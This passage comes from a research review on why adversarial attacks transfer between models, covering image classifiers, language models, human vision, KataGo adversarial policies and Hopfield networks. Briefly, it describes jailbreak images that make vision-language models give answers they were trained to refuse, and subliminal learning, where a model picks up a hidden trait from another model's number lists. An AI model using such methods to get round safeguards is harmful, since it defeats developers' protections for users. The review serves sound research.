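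The random baseline is probably too low, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting. If one of three wrong options attracted three quarters of all wrong answers, two models choosing independently would agree 59% of the time, about the rate Kim and colleagues found on Helm. They acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, and that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers closer to the truth. Errors in the answer key could also raise agreement, since two good models would both give a right answer that the key marks as wrong.

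Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure. Error consistency counts two models as agreeing even when they give different wrong answers, so they replaced it with a measure that compares the probabilities the models give to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. But this measure also assumes that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so a tempting wrong option can still make independent models look similar.

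Questions without answer options avoid that problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 small open-weight models to estimate 529 quantities and measured each error in powers of ten. Each model answered every question about 350 times, which separates its typical error on a question from the scatter of its individual answers. Across pairs of models, these typical errors had an average correlation of 0.83.

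Part of this correlation arises because all 15 models overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. With that trend removed, the correlation was still between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on how the researchers treated extreme values. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. Fortuna and Bertalanič say that similar training text, the construction of the questions or mistakes in the answer key could each produce such a correlation. An audit found possible mistakes in the key for 5.5% of the questions, but removing those questions changed little, so the key is not the main source. The researchers did not test frontier models.

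### Ordinary errors and adversarial weaknesses

The language-model studies are evidence that models from different companies don't fail independently, so someone who checks one model's answers with another will miss many errors. But none of the three studies altered inputs to cause failures, so they don't measure adversarial weakness. A model can give the same wrong answer however a question is worded, and it can answer another question correctly but fail after a tiny change to the input.

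Shared ordinary errors are neither sufficient nor necessary for an attack to transfer between models. Nakkiran's attacks nearly always fooled the network they targeted but almost never fooled a newly trained one, even though the networks had the same design and training data, which favour similar errors. Liu and colleagues and Waseda and colleagues attacked only images that the models being compared had classified correctly, so the models had no ordinary errors on those images to share, yet many of the attacks still transferred.

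## Why different models share weaknesses

An attack can fool two models that have no ordinary errors in common, so the models must be alike in some other way. The main candidates are their training data, architecture, starting weights and internal representations. Training produces the internal representations, so the other three could all act by shaping them. An experiment can separate these causes only if it changes one and keeps the rest fixed, but most experiments on transfer change several at once.

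### Learning the same fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues tested their claim that attacks transfer because networks learn the same fragile features from the same source of data. They trained five architectures on the shifted-label set, whose perturbations contain the fragile features that a ResNet-50 had learned. Each network's accuracy on ordinary photographs measured how well its architecture could learn those features. They also attacked standard networks of the same five architectures with adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50. The better an architecture had learned from the shifted-label set, the more often the attacks fooled its standard network. This was also true of targeted attacks, which counted as successful only if the network gave the chosen label.

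This experiment measures learning and transfer separately, so it avoids the circularity of using transfer to decide what counts as a feature. The result suggests that architecture affects transfer by influencing which fragile features a network learns. But there are only five data points, and only the architecture varied. All five designs learned from the same data, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if two networks learned from different data.

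### Sharing training images

In most studies of transfer, the attacker's model and the target have the same training set. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues considered this unrealistic and varied the overlap in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021). They used the same ResNet design for both models and trained each on half of a dataset, so the amount of training data stayed constant while the share of images the two halves had in common ranged from none to all. They also varied how many classes the two models shared, and measured an attack's success by how much it lowered the target's accuracy on the shared classes.

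| Dataset | Correlation of success with shared images | Correlation of success with shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Adversarial examples transferred more between models that shared more training images on three of the four datasets, but less on CIFAR-10. Richards and colleagues could not explain the difference, but one possible explanation is the length of training. They trained models for 200 passes through the data on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, but for only 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on Fashion-MNIST. Longer training fits individual images more closely, so sharing the same images could matter more.

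Part of the irregularity arose because an attack may push an image towards a class that the target doesn't have. Richards and colleagues designed an attack that repeatedly hides a random selection of the source's classes while it computes the perturbation, so it can't rely on any one of them. With this attack, the number of shared classes hardly affected success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, while success rose steadily with the share of common images. This is good evidence that shared images contribute to transfer on these datasets. However, the perturbation budget was 0.3 of the pixel range, almost ten times the usual 8/255, so the result may not hold for imperceptible changes.

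The two halves shared no images but came from one collection, as did the halves on which Szegedy and colleagues had observed transfer. Testing whether a common source matters requires models trained on different collections.

### Different datasets for the same task

Patil, Pathak and colleagues (2026) tested how well attacks transfer between models for network intrusion detection, the task of recognising malicious network traffic. They trained a random forest and an XGBoost model, both ensembles of decision trees, on each of two public datasets, CICIDS2017 and UNSW-NB15. They attacked all four models with BoundaryAttack, which needs only a model's predictions, not its gradients. The attacks transferred 89–100% of the time between models trained on the same dataset, but only 5–44% of the time between models trained on different datasets, even though all the inputs consisted of ten features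 with the same meaning in both datasets.

The gap is large, but Patil and colleagues found that the two datasets occupy largely separate regions of the ten-feature space. Even an unaltered record from one dataset is therefore unlike the data used to train a model on the other. An attack might fail because the target already handles such records differently, not because the two models lack a common weakness. Some apparent successes could also be records that the target would have misclassified without the attack. A fairer test would use two datasets collected in the same way on similar networks, and count only records that both models classify correctly before the attack.

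The high rate within a dataset should also be read with caution, because both kinds of model are built from decision trees and all the results come from a single attack. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) compares several attacks on intrusion-detection models. In that comparison, HopSkipJump, which also uses only a model's answers, succeeded 53% of the time on average, but its success rate varied widely between targets.

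### Shared adversarial directions

If two models have many directions of weakness, some of those directions are likely to coincide. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many perpendicular directions fool a model at a given image. They assumed that the loss is nearly linear close to the image, so a perturbation's effect depends on its angle to the gradient. Suppose the most effective perturbation needs only a fraction $\alpha$ of the budget to succeed. The largest number of perpendicular perturbations that each succeed with the full budget is then

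$$k = \min\big(\lfloor 1/\alpha^2 \rfloor,\; d\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. If a fifth of the budget is enough in the best direction, 25 perpendicular directions work, each of them a fifth as effective as the best one.

Tramèr and colleagues tested networks on handwritten digits with perturbations of $L_2$ length 5, or about 0.18 of the pixel range per pixel. They found an average of 44 such directions for a fully connected network, and about 25 of them also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the 44 directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. Convolutional networks shared fewer directions. The first had about 15, of which only two also fooled the second, although random mixtures still fooled the second 63% of the time.

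They also measured how far apart two models' decision boundaries are. Starting from a digit and moving in a fixed direction, they recorded where each model's answer changed. For most pairs among a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to either of them. This was true in adversarial directions, in random directions and in directions towards a digit of another class. An attack that goes a little past the source model's boundary therefore usually crosses the target model's too, which helps explain why larger perturbations transfer more often.

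In one comparison, the source model's decision boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction. The distance between the source's and target's boundaries was 0.32 when the target had standard training and 0.63 when it had an early form of adversarial training. A perturbation of length 5 easily crosses both boundaries in either case. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this form of adversarial training hardly moved the boundaries.

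### When the data alone provide the attack

Similar boundaries could come from the data or from the way models learn. Tramèr and colleagues found a case where the data alone are enough to produce an attack. They took the average 3 and the average 7, then shifted each digit in the direction from its own class average to the other, a perturbation that doesn't depend on any model.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy after the shift |
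|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The shift had an $L_2$ length of 4, and people could still easily recognise the digits. Any linear or quadratic model that was accurate on this task had to rely on the difference between the class averages, so all such models shared the weakness. Frei and colleagues' universal perturbation, a sum of cluster centres, works for a similar reason.

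The same researchers also constructed a case in which attacks do not transfer between models trained on the same data. They altered two pixels at the centre of each image so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The product of the two values then predicts the class perfectly, and a quadratic model can compute it but a linear model cannot. Before the alteration, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two kinds of model. Afterwards, both were still accurate and easy to fool, but neither model's adversarial examples fooled the other. The quadratic model failed when an attacker made the signs match in a 3 or differ in a 7, but the linear model ignored this change.

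The two models learned from the same images, so shared data is not enough for transfer. The example is artificial, and one model's design prevents it from using the best feature. Ordinary networks with different architectures can usually represent the same features, but one may not learn them as easily as another.

### Architecture and training method

In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022), Hwang, Han and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of ordinary networks. They attacked 69 ImageNet classifiers, all with clean accuracy between 79% and 83%, using 50 steps of PGD at 8/255. For each pair, they averaged the transfer rates in the two directions, using only images that both models classified correctly. They also trained two of the designs, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, several times each. Some versions differed only in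 their starting weights, some also in their optimiser settings, and some in their training method as well. The table converts their logarithmic scores back into typical transfer rates.

| What differs between the two models | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 69% | 67% |
| Optimiser settings as well, such as the learning rate | 57% | 68% |
| Training method as well, such as image edits or type of supervision | 26% | 31% |
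| Architecture, over all 69 models | 15% | 15% |

When models with the same architecture differed only in their starting weights, about two thirds of attacks still transferred. When they also differed in optimiser settings and training method, the rate fell by more than half, to 26–31%. The lowest rate, 15%, was between models with different architectures, but those models also differed in their starting weights, their optimiser settings and partly in their training methods. The difference between 15% and 26–31% is therefore only a rough guide to the effect of architecture.

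Hwang and colleagues then used 13 design choices in a statistical model to predict how well adversarial inputs transfer between networks. The basic type of network, such as a convolutional network or a transformer, mattered most. The first layer, which reads the pixels, and the size of the input image mattered about as much as the activation function or the presence of attention layers. Some changes that designers make for efficiency, such as using a convolution that needs less computation, had little effect.

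### Similar arrangements of features

The architecture and the data might matter because they shape how a network arranges its features. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in small linear networks that store seven classes in two dimensions, so the class directions must overlap. They varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together, then measured how well adversarial examples transferred between networks that differed only in their random seeds.

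| Evidence for the classes | Arrangement of class directions | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Varies from network to network | 5% |
| Correlated in pairs | Partly fixed, with paired classes at right angles | 33% |
| Correlated in a cycle, so that neighbouring classes often occur together | Nearly the same in every network | 98% |

The networks place classes that often occur together where they interfere least. When correlations link all the classes, the arrangement that achieves this is nearly unique, apart from rotations. The best perturbation depends only on how the stored directions overlap with the class directions, and rotating all of them together leaves these overlaps unchanged. Two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation therefore have the same best attack.

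The 5% figure is as informative as the 98% because, with independent evidence, attacks hardly ever transferred between networks that had the same design and learned the same task from the same kind of data. But the experiment changed the arrangement by changing the data, so it doesn't fully separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. A cleaner test would keep the data fixed and force some pairs of networks into the same arrangement and others into different ones.

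In image classifiers, the arrangement of class directions is fairly stable. Stevinson and colleagues compared the overlaps between these directions in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to lie close together. The correlations fit the high rates at which adversarial examples transfer between networks that differ only in their seeds, but they don't prove that the class directions cause the transfer.

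### Attacks on activations

Attacks would transfer much less between networks if they changed a network's internal activations instead of its input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a simple construction. Suppose a network's output is $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of $H$ activations and $w$ contains the weights applied to them. A second network has activations $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is a rotation. The two networks give the same output for every input because the rotations cancel. Any change to the input therefore changes both outputs by the same amount.

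Now suppose an attacker adds the same vector $\delta$ to the activations of both networks. The first output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. The best attack on the first network points along $w$. If $Q$ is a random rotation, the effect on the second network is in the wrong direction half the time, and its average size relative to the first is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

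With 512 activations, this is 3.5%. The attack transfers well only if the two networks represent things in nearly the same directions. Attacks on inputs, by contrast, transfer regardless of how the activations are rotated.

To test this on real classifiers, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. They searched for a single perturbation that would move 20 images from one class to another, and applied it either to the pixels or to the activations of a chosen layer. The pixel perturbations were about as effective on new networks as on the original ones, or slightly less so. The activation perturbations worked on the original networks but rarely on new ones. The few that transferred were mostly applied at the first layer, where the networks may have diverged least. Allowing larger perturbations, or optimising against several networks at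 once, did not improve transfer. All the perturbation budgets were at least 0.25, far above 8/255 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, so the experiment compares two kinds of attack but provides little evidence about how often imperceptible perturbations transfer.

Gupta and colleagues use the distinction to explain a negative result from 2024. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had designed images to make vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, give answers their developers had trained them to refuse. The images worked on the models used to make them but not on others. Javier Rando and colleagues independently found the same. This was surprising because attacks on image classifiers transfer easily.

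In many of these systems, an image encoder turns a picture into vectors, and a small network called the adapter passes them to a language model already trained on text. Gupta and colleagues argue that the picture therefore acts more like a change to the language model's activations than like an input. As this account predicts, they found that image attacks could transfer between models whose representations after the adapter were similar enough. Text attacks also transferred, although their success rate on individual models ranged from 0 to 100%. Models built on the same language model tended to share weaknesses to text attacks, while sharing an image encoder made little difference.

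The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A picture is still an input to the system as a whole, and Gupta and colleagues prove that two systems that respond identically to every picture are vulnerable to the same pictures. The failure to transfer therefore shows that the systems respond differently to altered pictures, and their differing representations may be the reason. The failure is also not universal, since Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues report that image perturbations made using public models affect closed ones.

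### When starting weights matter

A random seed largely determines the orientation of a network's activations, so anything that depends on that orientation should also depend on the starting weights. Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is a possible example. A teacher language model with some trait, such as an obsession with cats, generates lists of numbers, and a student model trained only on those numbers also becomes obsessed with cats. Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally transferred only when the teacher and student had started from the same model.

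A short calculation shows why shared starting weights could help. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the starting point by a small amount $\Delta$. For any input, its output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference moves the student in the direction $J^\top J \Delta$, and

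$$\Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's parameters therefore never move away from the teacher's, even if the input has nothing to do with cats. The argument fails if the student's starting weights differ from the teacher's, because the same parameter change could then have a completely different effect.

Later experiments cast doubt on whether a teacher and student must share starting weights for preferences to pass between them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) used versions of the small language model Pythia that differ in starting weights, training data order, or both. Preferences passed from teacher to student in every case. They also passed in both directions between models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, which cannot share starting weights because their layers differ in number and size. When students learned from the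 teacher's full output probabilities instead of its finished text, preferences also passed between models with different training corpora.

The effect may also be less general than it first seemed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a few small matrices added to them. In its experiments, the effect was strongest when these matrices were of intermediate size, and it disappeared when training adjusted all the weights. It also depended on whether the student received the same instructions during training and testing.

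Subliminal learning concerns what a model learns from another model's outputs, not whether both fail on the same altered input. Adversarial examples can transfer between models that do not share starting weights, as Hwang and colleagues' transfer rates of 67–69% show. Sharing them does not guarantee the same mistakes either, since Waseda and colleagues' networks started from the same weights but sometimes chose different wrong labels.

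### Why robust models make good sources

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, in *Uncovering Universal Features*, found that targeted attacks transfer substantially better when the source network has been made slightly robust by training it against very small perturbations. This held even between convolutional networks and transformers. It is the opposite of what we would expect if attacks transfer because two models share fragile features, since a source that ignores such features should produce attacks that transfer poorly. They suggest that a slightly robust network learns "universal" features, which overlap with those of every other network trained on the same data.

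*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found a similar pattern in untargeted attacks on ImageNet models. The attacks used four small designs as sources and eight larger ones as targets, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each design had a standard version and an adversarially trained one. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean more transfer.

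| Source | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Robust sources were better against both kinds of target, but by only 6 points against standard targets, compared with 35 against robust ones. Awad and colleagues took the standard models from a public library instead of training them, so some of the difference could come from other aspects of training. The accuracies also include images that a target might have misclassified without an attack, so it is safer to compare numbers within a column than across a row.

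The non-robust-feature account can accommodate these results if some features are more fragile than others. A standard network depends on many patterns that tiny changes can reverse, some of them peculiar to that network, and an attack can succeed by changing only the most fragile ones. A slightly robust network no longer depends on those, so an attacker has to change sturdier patterns, which other networks are more likely to use. This would explain why a little robustness helps attacks transfer, and it predicts that the advantage should shrink when the perturbation budget is too small to change the sturdier patterns. But it weakens the claim that non-robust features specifically cause transfer, because attacks would transfer through any pattern that both models use and that the budget is large enough to change.

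Other studies have examined whether robust networks become more alike. Haydn Jones and colleagues reported in 2022 that robust convolutional networks trained on ImageNet have very similar representations, whatever their architecture. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) examined which changes to an image leave a network's representation the same. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks with different architectures shared many of these invariances, but an adversarially trained network and a standard one shared fewer. That fits Awad and colleagues' finding that robust sources have a much larger advantage against robust targets.

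*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated Jones and colleagues' comparison with more similarity measures and datasets. On ImageNet, more robust networks again had more similar representations. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the similarity of representations of ordinary photographs showed no consistent trend as robustness increased. The networks' predictions on ordinary photographs agreed less often as robustness increased, though retraining only the last layer made them more similar.

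Klabunde and colleagues also tested networks on images rebuilt to contain only the features that one network uses, much like the robustified images of Ilyas and colleagues. On these images, networks agreed more as they became more robust, for both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. This test is more relevant to transfer because an attack on one network changes the features that network uses, and the attack transfers if a second network responds to the same change. Robust networks can therefore share weaknesses even if they give different answers to ordinary photographs.

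### Which causes experiments have isolated

Experiments have isolated the effect of starting weights most clearly. Attacks on inputs can transfer between networks that started from different weights, though attacks on activations rarely do. Architecture clearly matters for Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits, where changing only the type of model eliminated transfer. Its effect is harder to measure among ordinary ImageNet networks because they also differ in training, and the training method itself has a large effect.

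Richards and colleagues isolated the effect of training models on the same individual images, and found that it increases transfer on some datasets but isn't necessary for it. None of these experiments isolates the effect of drawing the images from a common source. That would require comparing networks with the same design and training method but independently collected photographs of the same classes. Shared data are not sufficient for transfer, because models trained on the altered digits or on Stevinson and colleagues' independent-evidence task were vulnerable, but attacks on one model rarely or never worked on another.

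Stevinson and colleagues prove that two of their linear networks have the same best attack if their internal arrangements are similar. In image classifiers, the evidence is only a correlation, because nobody in these studies changed the arrangement while keeping the data and the design fixed.

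## Whether people and other kinds of learner are brittle in the same way

Most of the models compared so far learned by fitting labels to a fixed collection of examples. If that makes them brittle, learners that learn in other ways should be harder to fool. Training without class labels is not enough to prevent the problem, since CLIP, which learns from captions, also mistakes noise-like images for bedrooms. Human vision, programs that learn Go by playing against themselves, and networks that store or model their data differently are better tests of whether the way a system learns makes it brittle.

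### People who see an image for a moment

Adversarial examples are usually defined as leaving a person's answer unchanged, so by that definition none can fool a person. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by counting an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label people give the unaltered image.

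The researchers computed each perturbation against ten ImageNet networks at once, because attacks that fool many networks are more likely to fool others. They also gave each network an extra first layer that blurs the outer parts of the image, as the eye does. Thirty-eight people saw each photograph for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a fifth of a second of random patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255 of its range, four times the usual limit. People could notice a change of that size, but with unlimited time they generally still recognised the right class.

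A perturbation might cause errors just by making the image harder to see. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues also turned the perturbation upside down, which keeps its strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the image. The table counts the people whose accuracy was lower with the real perturbation than with the upside-down one.

| Photographs | Lower than on clean images | Lower than with the flipped perturbation |
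|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 29 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Spiders and snakes | 19 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

If alignment made no difference, about half the people would have done worse with the real perturbation than with the flipped one. Across all trials, the difference was highly significant for the pets and the vegetables and borderline for the spiders and snakes.

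In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" with a budget of 40/255. They chose the attacker's target more than half the time in all three groups, so the perturbations carried some information about the target class. The bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

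Networks are much easier to fool than people. The same attacks succeeded 57–89% of the time on two networks that Elsayed and colleagues had not used to compute them, one of which was adversarially trained. Crawford and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network dropped to 3.7% accuracy with a perturbation limit of 3/255, less than a tenth of the limit used on people.

But that last comparison favors people, because the attacker could compute the network's gradients but not a brain's. Elsayed and colleagues therefore leave open two explanations for why people who have time to look are robust. Feedback connections in the brain, which have little time to act in 63 milliseconds, may correct the error. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that nobody can find by studying networks without such connections.

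### Which perturbations change what people see

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that subtle perturbations made to fool networks also bias people's choices. This bias is much weaker than a network's confident error. A person who still sees an elephant as an elephant can be slightly more likely to pick the attacker's class when forced to choose.

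*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports a stronger effect, in which perturbations with a small norm strongly and precisely change which object people see. This worked with perturbations generated from adversarially trained networks, but not with those from standard networks. The paper calls the altered images "wormholes" because each is a short step in pixel space from an image that people put in a different category. It treats its results as a lower bound on human sensitivity, since the networks are imperfect models of the brain and probably miss some of these images.

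This fits the earlier finding that attacks built on robust networks transfer well to other networks. It also makes it harder to tell whether an attack has fooled the observer or changed what the image shows. If most people now see a cat, a network that answers "cat" has arguably made no mistake. Bartoldson and colleagues attributed the limit they predict on robust accuracy to images like this.

The difference between the two kinds of source network matters for the claim about association. Adversarial training gives a network no causal knowledge, but it shifts the network towards patterns that people respond to. At least part of the gap between people and standard networks therefore seems to be a difference in which associations they use.

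Researchers also disagree about whether people can guess how a network will label an adversarial image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that they often can, for images ranging from television static to photographs and 3D objects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely across people and images. It fell to near chance after controls for the choice of images, the answer options and other design details. Much of the remaining agreement looked like educated guessing from superficial features such as colour. Even if people can predict a network's errors, this doesn't show that they make the same errors themselves.

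### Neurons in the monkey visual system

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) developed a way to aim attacks directly at primate brain activity, which avoided much of the problem of transferring attacks from models to brains. They found that neurons in the visual system are about as sensitive to adversarial perturbations as adversarially trained networks are. Many researchers had assumed that copying the brain's representations would make a network robust.

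The result suggests that animal vision appears robust partly because transferred attacks are weak. It also removes one reason to think that robust perception needs a different kind of learning, since networks that only fit labels can match the neurons' robustness. But disturbing a neuron's response doesn't necessarily change the animal's decision. A monkey might still recognise the object if later stages of its brain combine the responses of many neurons and correct for the disturbance. Those stages could also use knowledge of cause and effect.

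Brains may owe part of their robustness to noise rather than to what they have learned, which also complicates the comparison. A neuron responds slightly differently each time it receives the same image, and *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that adding similar randomness to artificial networks makes them less vulnerable. The responses to clean and attacked images then overlap, so the effect of the attack is harder to tell from ordinary variation. The same was true of networks that process sound.

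### Go programs that teach themselves

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by playing against itself rather than from a fixed dataset. Its network learns to suggest moves and to estimate who will win. Before each move, KataGo also searches through possible continuations, and programmers measure the amount of search in "visits". With enough visits, it plays far better than any person.

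Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network but not read its weights. The first successful attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. When the researchers blocked this strategy and repeated the training, they got a different attacker, whose training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

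The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits but loses to human amateurs.

This is brittleness in a broader sense than sensitivity to small changes in an image. The attacker's moves must be legal but are not limited by a norm, and the positions are very unlike those in KataGo's usual games. In both cases, the model makes an error that a person would easily avoid.

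*'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. Shin had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). By contrast, a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring attack from game records and used it to beat a KataGo bot after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. The champion Ke Jie has since said on a livestream that deliberately chaotic play can also beat the best programs, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), though this was a remark rather than a test result.

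### Attempts to remove the weakness

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. Wang and colleagues' original attacker then lost all 50 test games against a later version, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on newer networks and tried two others. For the first, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn to beat each other, for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, because convolutional networks might judge the safety of a group by a local rule that fails on rings.

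| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

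The new "gift" attack makes KataGo give away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from taking one back. Most of the other attacks were variations on the ring that would be no harder for a person to defend against than the original.

The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games when the defender had 4,096 visits. But protection against known attacks extended only partly to new ones, as with adversarially trained image classifiers.

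Training against a wider range of opponents may help. *StarCraft* programs, for example, have trained against leagues of rivals. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared such methods in a two-player task and found that they usually produced players harder to exploit than one trained alone. But a new opponent trained against each finished player still learned to beat it more than half the time.

### What the Go results mean for the claims about association and shared data

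KataGo generates its own training examples, so its failure is evidence against the idea that brittleness comes from training on a fixed, labelled dataset. But its network learns which positions go with winning, so learning by association could still be the cause.

The search is more informative, because it applies the rules of Go exactly and so gives KataGo a perfect model of what each move does to the board. More search reduces the attacker's success. One attacker's win rate fell from 65% when KataGo used 4,096 visits to 27% when it used 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, which did much of the research. But the undefended KataGo of 2022 still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. Knowing exactly what each move causes did not protect it, because the learned network decides which continuations the search explores and how good they look, and the network's errors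 can keep the search away from the right move.

The weakness also appears in programs that share no training games. Wang and colleagues' attacker, without any adjustment, won 6.1% of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It won 2.5% against the vision transformer at 512 visits, which Tseng and colleagues had trained only on its own games. These rates are low, but an attacker that amateurs can beat would win hardly any games against such strong programs without exploiting a shared flaw. People using the ring attack have beaten a wider range of programs.

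So programs can share a weakness without sharing training examples. These programs do share the rules of Go and a similar method of self-play, and strong players' games may resemble one another. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program whose only opponent plays as it does gains little from exploring odd positions. Lack of experience cannot be the whole explanation, since the defended programs had encountered many rings and still misjudged new ones.

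Even very simple self-play learners can be fragile. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied an attacker that removes some of a player's available actions. In a family of simplified poker games, well-chosen removals did 2.2 to 4.8 times as much damage as random ones, and the attack transferred between players. Some of the vulnerable players stored their knowledge in a plain table instead of a neural network. However, losing the best moves would hurt a perfect player too, so part of this damage is not evidence of a weakness in how the players learned.

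### Memories that store examples or features

A Hopfield network is a model of associative memory that stores patterns of $N$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. Given a damaged pattern, it changes the values step by step until it settles on a stored pattern. In a "dense" Hopfield network, the influence of each stored pattern grows with a power of its overlap with the current state, so close matches dominate.

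Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield trained such networks to recognise handwritten digits and found that attacks failed when a network had stored prototypes that looked like whole digits, but succeeded when it had stored features. Thériault (2026) offers an explanation in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, using a network that has to recover one hidden pattern from many stored noisy examples of it.

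When the noise is heavy, each example on its own is almost unrelated to the hidden pattern, but together they point to it. An attacker takes the hidden pattern and replaces a fraction $r$ of its values with those of a single stored example. The state's overlap with the hidden pattern falls to $1-r$, and its overlap with the example rises to $r$. The network still recovers the hidden pattern if

$$\eta\alpha\,(1-r)^{p-1} > r^{\,p-1},$$

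where $p$ is the power in the network's energy function, $\alpha$ is proportional to the number of examples, and $\eta$ depends on their noise. The largest attack that it can resist is therefore

$$r^* = \frac{(\eta\alpha)^{1/(p-1)}}{1+(\eta\alpha)^{1/(p-1)}}.$$

With $p = 4$ and $\eta = 1$, the network tolerates the replacement of half the values when $\alpha = 1$, and two thirds when $\alpha = 8$. For patterns of 1,024 values, this increase in $\alpha$ corresponds to an increase from about 175,000 examples to 1.4 million. Simulations of a network this size agreed well with the formula. Random replacements are far less effective, because they don't add up to any one stored example.

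When the noise is light, an attacker can still push the network onto a stored example, but this does no harm because every example closely resembles the hidden pattern, which is the right answer. Thériault argues that Krotov and Hopfield's prototypes protected their networks in the same way.

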